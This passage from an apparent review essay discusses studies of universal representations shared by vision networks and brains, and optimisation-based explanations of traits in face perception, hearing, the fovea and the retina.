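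A network can therefore get its usual RSA score from a few dimensions that most other networks share. The visual cortex could still have more than ten dimensions, because distances between patterns depend mostly on the directions in which activity varies most. Universal dimensions tend to be among these, so any reduction that kept the highest-variance directions might have preserved much of the score. Comparing the ten most universal dimensions with the ten highest-variance ones would help to show whether universality or variance explains the result.

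Chen and Bonner do not conclude that design is irrelevant. Networks within each set still differed considerably in their RSA scores, and many dimensions scored in the middle range on both universality and brain similarity.

### Stimuli on which networks agree or disagree

In a 2024 preprint, *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Eghbal Hosseini, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues searched for sentences and images that a group of networks represented similarly, and for others that the networks represented differently. They then measured how well the networks predicted brain responses to each kind. In both language and vision, the networks predicted responses better for the stimuli they represented similarly.

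This design scores the same whole networks on both kinds of stimulus, so a difference in capability between networks can't produce the effect. But the stimuli may differ in other ways. If people's brains respond more consistently to ordinary sentences than to odd ones, and networks' representations are also more similar for ordinary sentences, the same pattern would appear. Hosseini and colleagues did examine which features distinguish the two kinds of stimulus.

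### Breaking 162 networks into 50 dimensions each

The largest study of this kind is by Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They gave 162 vision networks 22,248 photographs, 12 from each of 1,854 categories of object, and recorded the second-to-last layer. For each network they computed the similarity of every pair of images from the distance between their patterns $z_i$ and $z_j$:

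$$S_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Identical patterns have a similarity of 1, and distant ones a similarity close to 0. The width $\sigma$ was chosen separately for each network. Mahner and colleagues then looked for 50 dimensions that would reproduce this table of similarities,

$$S_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{50} W_{ik} W_{jk}, \qquad W_{ik} \ge 0,$$

where $W_{ik}$ is the weight of image $i$ on dimension $k$. For example, two photographs of dogs might both have large weights on a dimension for animals, which would add to their similarity, while a banana would have a weight near zero there. Because no weight can be negative, dimensions can only add similarity and never cancel each other. This tends to make each one easy to read as a group of images with something in common.

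A dimension's universality is its average agreement, corrected for chance, with the dimensions it is paired with in the other 161 networks. The agreement between two dimensions is the squared cosine of the angle between their lists of weights, and each pair of networks has its dimensions matched one to one so that the total agreement is as high as possible. To correct for chance, the images were shuffled 1,000 times to find the level $a$ that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded. An agreement of $s$ then became $(s-a)/(1-a)$, or zero if $s$ was below $a$. With $a = 0.2$, an agreement of 0.6 counts as 0.5.

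The scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54. To estimate a ceiling for these scores, Mahner and colleagues repeated the factorisation of the same network from different starting points, and found a median agreement of 0.84. The most universal dimension reached about 64% of this ceiling. Retraining the networks would probably have lowered the ceiling, as they point out, so the true shortfall may be smaller. The scores are lower than those of Chen and Bonner partly because the test is stricter. If one network has a single dimension for animals and another has separate dimensions for mammals and birds, a weighted sum of the second network's dimensions can still recover the animal dimension, but one-to-one pairing finds only partial agreement.

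When Mahner and colleagues scored each network only against other classes of architecture, the new scores correlated with the old at 0.83. This check matters because 99 of the 162 networks were convolutional, so a network could have scored high just because the collection contained many networks with similar architectures. The networks also ranked similarly (a correlation of 0.81) on a different set of photographs, which showed objects in cluttered rooms and from unusual angles.

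The universal dimensions matched biological vision better than the others. Mahner and colleagues used each network's 50 dimensions to predict responses at 298 reliable electrode sites in the IT of two macaques that had seen the same photographs. Networks with higher average universality predicted these responses better, with a correlation of 0.74. They also more often matched people's choices of the odd one out among three objects, with a correlation of 0.76 in a data set of about 4.6 million choices.

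Within a network, too, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted IT better than the other half. In odd-one-out tests, choices based on it matched people's 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the less universal half and 33% for guessing. The difference between the halves is consistent but small.

Mahner and colleagues also removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the network's similarity structure. The loss was almost unrelated to how universal the dimension was (the median correlation within networks was 0.08). Dimensions peculiar to one network contribute about as much to its similarity structure as universal ones, so networks share far less than their whole representation with each other and with brains.

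### How much the design of a network matters

Mahner and colleagues compared groups of networks that differed in one respect and were otherwise as similar as possible.

| What differed | Networks compared | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64, all trained to name ImageNet objects | No significant difference |
| Training task | 23 copies of ResNet-50 | Highest for naming objects and scenes, lowest for tasks on flat image features |
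| Method of training without labels | 10 copies of ResNet-50 | Higher for contrastive methods, just short of significance |
| Training with or without captions | 9 transformers | Lower for captions alone, not significant |
| Size of the ImageNet collection | 6 trained on the usual version, 6 on a larger one | No difference |
| Web collection of images and captions | 7 of the same design | Scores closer together than in random groups of seven |
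| Subject of the photographs | 4 of the same design | 0.056 for faces alone, 0.102 and 0.106 for varied objects |

They conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. Many different designs do arrive at universal dimensions, but several of the groups are too small to rule out a sizeable effect of design. The difference between contrastive and other methods was large relative to the spread within each group, but with only ten networks it was not statistically significant. Architecture could account for anywhere from none to 29% of the variation, given the uncertainty in the estimate.

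The training task accounted for about 60% of the variation among the 23 copies of ResNet-50. All 23 scored low compared with the full collection of networks, which Mahner and colleagues attribute to narrow training tasks. Results from the four networks trained on different subjects also suggest that training on a narrow range of images leads to fewer universal dimensions, although their training sets differed in size too.

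More capable networks were not more universal. Among the 101 networks with a known accuracy at naming ImageNet objects, accuracy and universality had a rank correlation of −0.04. Across all 162 networks, the number of parameters and universality had a correlation of 0.08. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that agreement rises with capability, so these results count against it, at least for vision networks in this range. A defender could reply that accuracy on one set of photographs is a narrow measure of capability.

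### Strong, semantic or easy to fit

Universal dimensions might match the brain simply because they are the strongest dimensions, which any noisy measurement would pick up first, and not because networks and brains share a way of seeing. Chen and Bonner tested this by controlling for each dimension's rank by strength. The correlation between universality and brain similarity fell from 0.61 to 0.29 for networks with different starting weights, from 0.65 to 0.40 for different architectures and from 0.68 to 0.32 for different tasks. Strength therefore explains much of the relationship in their data, but not all of it.

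In Mahner and colleagues' data, a dimension's universality was almost unrelated to how much it contributed, so strength explains much less. The two findings are compatible because principal component analysis yields thousands of very weak dimensions that are unlikely to recur, whereas a factorisation with only 50 dimensions leaves most of them out.

The match might also come entirely from shared categories, since IT activity and networks trained to name objects both separate animals from tools. Universal dimensions are more meaningful than the rest. Mahner and colleagues had people look at the 64 images with the largest weights on a dimension and say what they shared. Raters found nothing in common for 78% of low-universality dimensions, but for only 4% of high-universality ones. Of the high-universality dimensions, 80% grouped images by concept, whether or not the images looked alike. Chen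 and Bonner likewise found that the 100 most universal dimensions of a late layer arranged images somewhat as a language model arranges their captions (a correlation of 0.37), while the 100 least universal did not (0.00).

Mahner and colleagues then adjusted for how closely each network's dimensions followed object categories. The correlation between universality and prediction of IT hardly changed, at 0.76, while the correlation between universality and human choices fell from 0.76 to 0.58. But this adjustment compares whole networks and does not remove the categories from their representations. A stronger test would look for agreement about images within a category, such as which two chairs are most alike. Mahner and colleagues tried this, but 12 images per category were too few, and the scores were no better than chance.

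Results from other layers are some further evidence that categories are not the whole explanation. In an early layer, raters judged only 3% of dimensions to be purely semantic and another 14% to be a mixture of semantic and visual, yet the correlation between universality and prediction of IT was still 0.53. The correlation was highest, at 0.91, in a layer somewhat before the one used in the main analysis.

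Another concern is that some dimensions are easy to predict from almost any record of an image. Overall brightness, for example, might appear in every network and brain without any learning. Both studies therefore examined untrained networks, whose weights are random. In Chen and Bonner's untrained networks, universality and brain similarity correlated at 0.84, higher than in any of the trained sets, so a high correlation alone is not evidence of learned similarity. Trained networks differ from untrained ones in their level of brain similarity, which rises steeply among their most universal dimensions and only gently among those of untrained networks. The universal dimensions of late untrained layers mostly reflect simple features such as broad gradients of light.

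Mahner and colleagues found a similar contrast for IT. Untrained networks agreed with each other about as much as trained ones did (average scores of 0.223 and 0.196), but they agreed little with trained networks (0.047). Their agreement with each other was also unrelated to how well they predicted IT (a correlation of 0.06). It did correlate with how well they predicted human choices (0.67), although untrained networks predicted those choices correctly only 35% of the time. Dimensions computed directly from the pixels scored no higher than random noise.

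The fitting procedure could also produce a relationship between universality and brain prediction. Chen and Bonner got the same pattern with a different form of regression, and again when they predicted each dimension from the single best-matching unit or voxel instead of a weighted sum. Mahner and colleagues gave every network the same number of dimensions, so none had an advantage from size. However, their factorisation recovers some dimensions much less reliably than others, with agreement between repeated runs on the same network ranging from 0.23 to almost 1. An unreliable dimension will score low on universality and probably predict the brain poorly, so part of the gap in brain prediction between universal and other dimensions may be due to the method.

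All of these results are correlations, but Mahner and colleagues also compared nine networks before and after further training to match human judgements of similarity. Average universality rose from 0.203 to 0.258, increasing in eight of the nine networks, and the correlation between predicted and real IT responses rose from 0.352 to 0.404. Making a network more human-like therefore tends to make it more like other networks. This is less surprising if most of the other networks already reflect human interests through the photographs and labels they were trained on. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection favours networks built for tasks that people find useful.

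### Single units and different people

Principal components and tables of similarities are both unaffected by rotation, so neither study shows whether individual units in networks and brains have similar tuning. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) find that brains and networks both favour certain axes over rotated versions of them, in hearing as well as vision, and that the axes of trained networks line up with those of the sensory cortex.

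If so, measures that ignore rotation miss some of the similarity between networks and brains. But fMRI measures the tuning of voxels, so agreement found with it may not extend to single cells.

A dimension also has to recur across people to count as a feature of the human brain. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2026) compares the geometry of different people's brain responses as they look at scenes. Vision networks matched the brain best in the regions where the viewers' geometries were most alike. This fits the idea that networks share mainly the part of the representation that people have in common. But a region with a cleaner fMRI signal will show higher agreement both between people and with networks, so differences in noise could produce some of this pattern.

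The match also depended on what the scenes contained. In one region towards the side of the brain, a subset of images with people or animals seemed to account for a disproportionate share of the match. Language models given captions of the scenes had a different profile from the vision networks, without the usual progression from early to late visual areas.

These comparisons all rely on knowing which responses belong to the same image. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) aligns different people's fMRI responses without that information. As with the translation of text embeddings, this can work only if the two sets of responses already have much the same geometry, and if that geometry is irregular enough that they fit together in only one way.

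## The view that training networks under chosen constraints explains why brains are as they are

Biologists cannot rerun evolution with one pressure removed to see how the brain turns out, but they can retrain a network with a different objective, different images, another architecture or another learning rule, and check whether some property of the brain still appears in it. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, argue that this makes it possible to study why brains work the way they do. Neuroscientists have long described what nervous systems do, and they are getting better at explaining how, but they rarely ask why. The proposed answer is an optimisation explanation, in which a brain has a property because optimising for a particular task under particular constraints produces it.

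This "evolution in silico" argument depends on properties that differ between networks, so universal dimensions are of little use to it. Its defenders have instead studied more specific traits. The best-known studies are about faces, and there are similar ones on hearing, the eye and the maps on the surface of the cortex.

### The inference in steps

Call the brain property X and the task Y. The argument then runs:

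1. Networks optimised for Y develop X, although nobody built X into them.
2. Comparable networks optimised for other tasks do not develop X.
3. People or animals are good at Y, and their brains have X.
4. X in brains is therefore probably a result of optimisation for Y.

The conclusion is a judgement of likelihood, so it can be written as a ratio:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(X \mid \text{optimised for } Y)}{P(X \mid \text{optimised for something else})}.$$

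Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brain feature X appears in 9 of 10 networks trained for Y and in 1 of 10 trained for something else. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that Y explains X, or odds of 1 to 4, should now raise the odds to 9 to 4, or about 69%. If X instead appears in 9 of 10 networks of both kinds, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4. The networks trained for Y are equally brain-like in both cases, so a good match between one network and one brain area is not, by itself, evidence about why the brain area is the way it is.

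Ten networks of each kind is also a small sample. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group, which turns 9/10 and 1/10 into 10/12 and 2/12 and lowers the ratio from 9 to 5. More training runs would settle that uncertainty. But the fractions apply to the brain only if optimisation for Y would produce X about as often in living tissue as in software, and more training runs can't test that.

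### A separate system for faces

More than 20 years ago, Nancy Kanwisher's group found the fusiform face area, a small region of the temporal lobe that responds specifically to faces. People who lose it have a permanent deficit in processing faces. It isn't obvious why the brain has a separate region for faces instead of using the same system that recognises other things.

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, tested whether the separation results from optimising for faces and other things together. They trained one convolutional network to identify people from their faces, one to name objects, and a dual-task network to do both. According to Michalowski's MIT News article *An optimized solution for face recognition* (2022), the images covered more than 1,700 people and hundreds of kinds of object. The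 dual-task network had a single list of possible answers that included both individual people and kinds of object, and the researchers gave the network no indication of which images were faces.

The network trained only on faces did poorly on objects, and the one trained only on objects did poorly on faces, so the two tasks make different demands. A network trained on both could still learn features that serve both, or it could divide its filters, or feature detectors, between the tasks. To find out which had happened, Dobs and colleagues ranked the filters in a layer of the dual-task network by how much each one contributed to recognising faces, removed the top 20% and tested the network again on both tasks. They then did the same with the top filters for objects.

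In the network's later layers, removing the face filters mainly harmed face recognition, and removing the object filters mainly harmed object recognition. If the two tasks had relied on the same filters, either removal would have harmed both about equally. The early layers served both tasks. The brain has a similar order, with general visual processing first and face-specific processing later. Kanwisher told Michalowski that the brain has a separate system for faces because "that is what an optimized solution looks like."

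The result is good evidence that a separate system can arise without anyone building it in, but weaker evidence that faces are distinctive. Dobs and colleagues also found varying degrees of segregation for other visual categories, and they conjecture that optimisation generally produces specialised parts in both brains and machines. The training set may also have contributed, because the possible answers included more people than kinds of object, which could favour giving many filters to faces. A later study, *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, raises a further difficulty because it found face-selective units in a network that never had to identify anyone.

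Unlike cells in the cortex, the filters in a convolutional layer have no position relative to one another. The study can therefore suggest why the brain processes faces separately, but not why the cells that do so are grouped in one patch.

### Seeing faces and telling them apart

People are much worse at recognising upside-down faces than upright ones, and the drop is disproportionately large compared with other objects. They are also less accurate with faces of races they have less experience with. Psychologists long took such effects as signs that face recognition is special. In *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked whether the effects result from optimising for face recognition.

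Comparing a face network with an object network would leave the cause unclear, because the face network was both trained on more faces and trained to tell them apart. Dobs and colleagues therefore trained another network to name objects and to detect faces without identifying whose they were, and they matched its exposure to faces to that of the face network. They used further networks to test whether the effects depend on faces at all, or on the faces being upright.

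| What the network learned to do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tell individual faces apart | Human-like effects, including worse performance on inverted faces |
| Name objects | No such effects |
| Name objects and detect faces, with matched face experience | No such effects |
| Tell cars apart | Worse performance on inverted cars |
| Tell inverted faces apart | Worse performance on upright faces |

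The detection network is the important control because it was exposed to faces without having to tell them apart, and it did not show the human effects. A detector can rely on what all faces have in common, whereas identifying someone depends on small differences between faces. Cars also produced an inversion effect, so Dobs and colleagues suggest that the computations behind face recognition may not be so special. This broadens the description of Y. The task that leads to an inversion effect seems to be telling apart similar members of a category that one nearly always sees the same way up, and most people practise this most with faces.

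A network that is poor at recognising faces has less accuracy to lose when the faces are upside down. The lack of an inversion effect in the object and detection networks is therefore strongest as evidence if those networks recognise upright faces well above chance.

Experience still matters, even if exposure alone is not enough. In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) varied how much face experience their networks received, which no one could do with children. The inversion effect and the disadvantage for faces of other groups both grew with more experience of upright faces from the network's "own group". This agrees with the detection control if experience has these effects only when the network must tell faces apart.

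Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that FaceNet, a face-recognition network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, would show an other-race effect if its training set left out East Asian faces. The objective would be unchanged, so the effect depends on the inputs as well as the task. They also predict that FaceNet would perform more like a person if it learned only about 5,000 faces, roughly the number people know.

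Some human traits may come from a combination of tasks. People see faces in clouds and electrical sockets, an illusion called pareidolia. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, trained networks on various combinations of identifying faces, detecting faces, naming objects and detecting objects. They used RSA to compare the networks with human brain responses measured by magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that neural activity produces. Human-like pareidolia emerged in networks optimised to recognise both faces and objects. Researchers who trained networks on one task at a time could have missed this and wrongly concluded that neither task was relevant.

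### What a fair comparison requires

Kanwisher and colleagues attach several conditions to the argument, and the likelihood ratio shows why each is needed. Its numerator concerns optimisation for Y in general, so X should still appear when the hyperparameters change. These are the settings a researcher fixes before training, such as the number of layers or the size of each learning step. If X appears in deep networks but not in shallow ones, depth may explain it as well as Y does.

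Estimating the denominator requires many contrasting tasks, because "something else" is in practice an average over whatever alternatives the researcher happened to train. Suppose X appeared in none of ten networks trained to judge how far an image had been rotated, but in nine of ten trained to name scenes. Y would look like an excellent explanation of X when compared with the rotation task, but like no explanation at all when compared with scene naming.

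Researchers should also preregister their predictions, recording them before training the networks. A brain area has so many properties that anyone who looks through them afterwards will find some that fit. If each of 20 independent, irrelevant properties has a 5% chance of showing the right pattern by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

Even when all these conditions are met, Kanwisher and colleagues don't claim that the network and the brain share a mechanism. Optimisation for Y could explain why both have X even if they produce it by different steps, much as the demands of flight explain why birds and bats both have wings, though the wings are built differently.

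Finding that Y yields X also doesn't explain why it does. For the face system, the single-task networks provide part of the explanation. Features learned for faces worked poorly for objects, and vice versa, so sharing features at every stage would probably have reduced accuracy. For inversion, the car result rules out any explanation that depends on eyes, noses and mouths. But researchers still have to work out what the network learns about upright faces that fails when they are inverted.

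### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

The argument would be in trouble if every task had countless unrelated solutions. A network and a brain could then both be good at Y without having any reason to agree on X. The contravariance principle of Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins is a reply to this worry. Write $S(Y)$ for the set of systems that can do Y. If a harder task $Y^{+}$ demands everything that Y does and something more, then

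$$S(Y^{+}) \subseteq S(Y).$$

The set of solutions shrinks as the demands grow, which is where the name comes from.

An invented example shows how this helps. Of 1,000 possible designs, 600 can tell a face from a chair, and 330 of those have property X. Only 30 can also identify a thousand people, and 28 of those have X. If we know only that a brain can tell faces from chairs, the chance that it has X is 55%. If we also know that it can identify a thousand people, the chance rises to 93%. By this reasoning, the simplified tasks that make laboratory models easy to understand are a poor choice for explaining brains, because they allow so many solutions that neither a match nor a mismatch between model and brain means much.

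It follows logically that the set of solutions shrinks as a task gets harder, but not that the remaining solutions become more alike. The 30 designs could have been 15 with X and 15 without, no more alike than before. A task also leaves much of a system's internal code undetermined, as with the two-layer linear network discussed earlier, so something besides difficulty has to narrow the options. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proposes economy as this added constraint and argues that minimal solutions to hard tasks align strongly.

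The convergence that Huh and colleagues infer from the same principle would be a problem for an optimisation explanation. If every sufficiently hard task led to the same representation, the contrast networks would also have X, and the likelihood ratio would fall to 1. Cao and Yamins consider a network and a brain that share a demanding goal. Their principle explains a particular trait by a particular goal only if other goals lead to different representations. At the scale of the face studies, different goals evidently did so, since the networks trained for objects and for faces could not perform each other's tasks.

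### Evolution and learning in one process

One objection to calling network training "evolution" is that a network usually starts with random weights and acquires everything it knows in a single process, whereas much of what animals can do comes from the genome. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, points out that a colt walks within hours and that spiders are born ready to hunt. When mice of one species are raised by foster mothers of a closely related one, they still dig the burrows of their biological parents. Zador therefore describes two nested loops of optimisation, an outer one in which evolution works over generations and an inner one in which an individual learns during its life. Network training has to accomplish what both loops do. Zador suggests that supervised learning, the usual method of training on labelled examples,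 might as accurately be called "supervised evolution".

If a network trained on faces develops a separate face system, the result doesn't show whether people inherit theirs or acquire it in childhood. Kanwisher and Dobs accept this, and told Michalowski that their network shows only that such a system can form without an innate face mechanism. A defender can add that the question was why the brain has a separate system, and that "because it suits the task" is an answer whether evolution or learning did the optimising, though other evidence is needed to establish which did.

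For faces, that other evidence suggests a mixture of evolution and experience. Babies can distinguish faces soon after birth, and monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer them at first sight. Duchaine, Rezlescu and colleagues (2023) studied Claudio, a man whose joint disorder holds his head rotated back between his shoulder blades, so he has seen more faces upside down relative to his own than matched to it. If experience alone produced the inversion effect, his should be reversed, and if evolution alone produced it, his should be normal. He detected and matched faces about equally well in both orientations, while the comparison group did much worse with inverted faces. Duchaine and colleagues conclude that both evolved mechanisms and experience contribute. Claudio did clearly better with upright faces on a different task, spotting faces whose eyes and mouth had been flipped, so the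 mixture may vary between abilities.

The objection has a harder version, because the two loops can't reach the same solutions. Training adjusts each weight of a network directly. Evolution can only change the genome, and the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Zador estimates that specifying the targets of $10^{14}$ connections among $10^{11}$ neurons would take

$$10^{14} \times \log_2 10^{11} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits},$$

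which is hundreds of thousands of times what the human genome can hold. (The worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, has no such problem.) In large brains the genome must therefore encode rules for wiring, a restriction that Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. An arrangement that depends on millions of finely tuned weights is within easy reach of network training, but a mammal could get it only by learning.

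Ordinary network training is a reasonable stand-in for the way people acquire a trait through experience. For a trait that is present at birth, a better test would have an outer loop that searches for short wiring rules and an inner loop in which each resulting network learns from a limited amount of experience. Researchers already do part of the outer loop by hand. For example, designers choose the wiring of a convolutional network, and Zador counts that wiring as the kind of constraint one would expect evolution to provide in an animal. If a network develops a trait because of its wiring and its task together, the result is not evidence that the task alone would have been enough.

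### Whether evolution optimises at all

The other objection is that natural selection need not produce the best design. It keeps what works well enough and can modify only what is already there, and some traits spread by chance or are side effects of others. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this complaint in 1979 about biologists who explained every trait as an adaptation. If a feature of the brain is an accident of history, showing what it is optimal for doesn't explain why the brain has it.

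Network training doesn't guarantee the best solution either, which partly answers the objection. Training starts from a random point and makes many small improvements until it stops at a good solution. Hasson and colleagues compare both brains and artificial networks to evolution in this respect, describing them as products of blind fitting to the world. The optimisation argument requires only that selection or learning favoured Y strongly enough for the usual consequences of doing Y well to appear.

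Those consequences don't have to be useful. Being bad at recognising upside-down faces benefits nobody, but networks develop this inversion effect as a result of becoming good at upright faces. The optimisation explanation therefore treats it as a side effect, which fits Gould and Lewontin's warning against assuming that every trait is an adaptation. Training networks is a good way to discover side effects because researchers can see what accompanies a skill without having to guess what each part is for.

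Hasson and colleagues draw a less favourable lesson from the same comparison. They think people mistake the products of blind fitting for elegant design, when these products reflect a mindless process and the structure of the world. A tidy arrangement inside a face network may reflect how faces vary, and would then appear under any objective that required detailed information about faces. Some features that optimisation explanations attribute to the task may therefore come from the inputs, which is a reason to vary the inputs separately from the task. This doesn't refute optimisation explanations in general.

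Evolutionary history remains an alternative explanation for a trait when training on no plausible task produces it. The vertebrate retina has its light-sensitive cells behind the nerve fibres, which leaves a blind spot where the fibres exit the eye. The octopus retina has the opposite arrangement and no blind spot. Good vision alone would not favour the vertebrate arrangement, which probably arose from the way the eye develops from the embryonic brain. A defender of optimisation could always propose another constraint, such as a limit on space or energy, and keep adding constraints until a network produced the trait. With that much freedom the method could account for anything, so the constraints, like the predictions, need to be fixed in advance and to have some biological support independent of the trait they are meant to explain.

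## Constraints varied in models of hearing, the eye and cortical maps

Anatomists have measured many limits of the ear and the eye independently of neural networks, so researchers who build those limits into a model did not invent them to get the right answer. In the best studies, researchers change one limit, or one feature of the training environment, and check whether a human or animal trait disappears. Studies that only show a trait appearing in a trained network provide weaker evidence. For example, Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026), in *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, trained a network to recognise the speech of one cued talker, and it succeeded and failed at selective listening much as people do.

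### Pitch in unnatural sound worlds

A voice or a violin note has a fundamental frequency and harmonics at whole-number multiples of it, so a note at 200 Hz also has energy at 400 Hz, 600 Hz and so on. People perceive the fundamental as pitch, even when it is missing from the sound. They judge pitch best when the sound contains low-numbered harmonics. The traditional explanation is that the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates frequencies, can separate only the low-numbered harmonics from each other.

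Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021), in *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*, trained networks to sort 50-millisecond clips of speech and music into 700 narrow bands of fundamental frequency. The clips included background noise and passed through a simulation of 100 auditory nerve fibres before reaching the networks. The researchers kept the ten most accurate of 400 architectures and ran five classic listening experiments on them. These networks reproduced the main human result in all five, although their training used no data from human listeners. Across all 400 architectures, more accurate networks also tended to give more human-like results in four of the five experiments.

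Saddler and colleagues then retrained the ten architectures under altered conditions. In some, they changed how precisely nerve fibres fire in time with the sound wave. In the human ear, this synchrony probably extends to about 3,000 Hz.

| What changed in training | Result |
|---|---|
| Less background noise, or none | Poor pitch judgements once the two lowest harmonics were missing |
| Synthetic tones with natural average spectra | Human pattern kept |
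| Synthetic tones with most energy at high frequencies | Human pattern reversed (correlation with human results −0.98) |
| Nerve timing limited to 1,000, 320 or 50 Hz | Worse judgements, and generally fewer harmonics that allowed good ones |
| Nerve timing extended to 6,000 or 9,000 Hz | Little change |
| Cochlear filters twice as broad or twice as narrow | Little change for sounds with low harmonics |

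Changing the filters did not move the point at which judgements deteriorate. It stayed near the sixth harmonic, even with an artificial cochlea that separated all harmonics equally well. This counts against the traditional explanation that people depend on low harmonics because their filters are coarse, which predicts that the point would move. Changing the sounds, by contrast, reversed the dependence on low harmonics.

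The effect of noise also makes sense as an adaptation. Noise sometimes masks the lowest harmonics, so a listener who relied on them alone would often fail. Networks trained without noise could ignore the higher harmonics. They still discriminated pure tones to within 1%, so they had not simply failed to learn.

Saddler and colleagues chose the ten architectures for natural sounds and a human cochlea and did not repeat the search for each altered world, which may have put the altered networks at a disadvantage. This can't explain the reversal, because those networks became good at exactly the sounds that people find hard. A more mundane explanation is that networks do best on test tones that resemble their training sounds, and Saddler and colleagues accept this as part of the reason.

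When the networks learned their own filters from raw sound, they became clearly less human-like in two of the five experiments, so training to estimate pitch is not enough to produce a human-like cochlea. *Models optimized for real-world tasks reveal the task-dependent necessity of precise temporal coding in hearing* reports that how much precise nerve timing matters depends on the task.

### Locating sounds without echoes

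If two loudspeakers in different places each play a click, one just after the other, a listener hears a single click from the location of the first. This is called the precedence effect. Hearing researchers had long suspected that it is an adaptation to echoes, which arrive late and from misleading directions, but they could not test this by raising people without echoes.

Francl and McDermott (2020), in *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted*, did the equivalent with networks. They simulated rooms with echoes and background noise, filtered each sound as the head and outer ears would, and trained networks to locate its source. They tried about 1,500 architectures and kept ten, according to MIT News' *Where did that sound come from?*. On new simulated sounds, the best networks were off by an average of 4.4 degrees horizontally and 5.3 vertically,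 not counting front-back confusions. The networks also did about as well as people on recordings from a mannequin's ears in a real conference room, and they showed the precedence effect.

Francl and McDermott then retrained the networks in three altered environments: one without echoes, one without background noise, and one with only artificial sounds of narrow frequency range. The precedence effect vanished in the networks trained without echoes and hardly changed in the others. Training without noise most distorted the way accuracy improves as a sound covers more frequencies. Training on narrow-band sounds most distorted the response to a change of ears, which in people mainly impairs judgements of a sound source's height.

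The unusual training conditions did not weaken all the human-like traits together, as they should have if they had simply damaged the networks. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the precedence effect is useful because of echoes. However, the networks had to report one location, whereas people hear two clicks when the delay is long enough. Francl and McDermott also acknowledge that their two stages, choosing an architecture and training its weights, do not correspond neatly to evolution and development.

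### The fovea as a substitute for zoom

Primates see sharply only at the centre of gaze, where the fovea samples the image most densely. The usual explanation is that this saves resources. Cheung, Weiss and Olshausen (2016), in *Emergence of foveal image sampling from learning to attend in visual scenes*, put the output of the human retina at about 300,000 distinct samples. These would cover a square only five degrees across if they were packed evenly at the highest density, and would be too coarse to resolve the largest letter on an eye chart if they were spread evenly over the whole visual field.

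Cheung and colleagues tested whether training would produce a fovea. Their model had 144 sensors, each taking a weighted average over a small blurred spot. The sensors started in an even 12-by-12 grid, and training could change each one's position and width. The network had four glimpses to identify a handwritten digit among up to 20 distracting fragments, and it chose where to point the sensors for each glimpse.

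When the array could only move, as an eye does, its sensors became narrow and dense in the middle and wide and sparse towards the edge. This difference was larger when the digits varied in size. When the network could also zoom, which no primate eye can do, the sensors stayed much more uniform in width and spacing.

| Version of the model | Error, digits of one size | Error, digits of varying size |
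|---|---|---|
| Fixed even grid that can move | 11.8% | 31.9% |
| Learned sensor layout that can move | 5.1% | 24.4% |
| Learned sensor layout that can move and zoom | 4.0% | 24.1% |

The two learned versions performed almost equally well, so the version with zoom lacked a fovea because zoom made one largely unnecessary, not because its training had failed. This is good evidence about the model, but handwritten digits are very different from natural scenes, and Cheung and colleagues do not report how much the layouts varied between training runs.

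Researchers can also build in a fovea and vary the task it is used for. In *Why We Look Where We Look*, Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with simulated foveal vision to understand scenes. The agent learned to look where people look, for example at faces, bodies, text and objects that someone in the scene is grasping. Agents trained to search or classify scenes predicted human fixations less well, and so did agents whose peripheral vision was better or worse than a person's. These changes reduced the match to human fixations but did not eliminate it, which supports the chosen task and human-like peripheral vision over the alternatives tested but doesn't show that either is necessary.

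### The optic nerve and the size of the brain behind it

A typical ganglion cell, one of the cells that carry the retina's output, responds to light at the centre of a small area of the visual field and is inhibited by light around it, or the reverse. Cells in the primary visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at particular orientations. Earlier theories derived both patterns from efficient coding but assumed that the retina and cortex minimise different quantities, without a clear reason for the difference.

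Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, studied a physical bottleneck in networks trained on a single task. Each network joined a two-layer "retina" to a "cortex" of up to four convolutional layers and learned to name objects in small greyscale photographs. The retina's output had either 32 channels, as many as the layers around it, or a bottleneck of 4, 2 or 1. They trained ten networks of each design from different random weights.

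With 32 channels, the model retina's output units mostly preferred oriented edges. With the bottleneck, which left fewer channels, they developed the centre-and-surround pattern, and oriented units appeared one layer later, as in the brain. A further narrow layer, representing the relay between retina and cortex, also developed the centre-and-surround pattern. Lindsey and colleagues then let every retinal unit learn its own filter, so that the network had few output units but no limit on the types of unit. The pattern still appeared, which suggests that the small number of cells causes it.

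Lindsey and colleagues also tried to produce the pattern without a bottleneck, by adding noise to the images and a penalty on retinal activity, as an earlier theory suggested, but the units stayed oriented. They note that their set-up differs from the earlier theory's in many ways. Still, few studies of this kind test a rival constraint as well as the favoured one.

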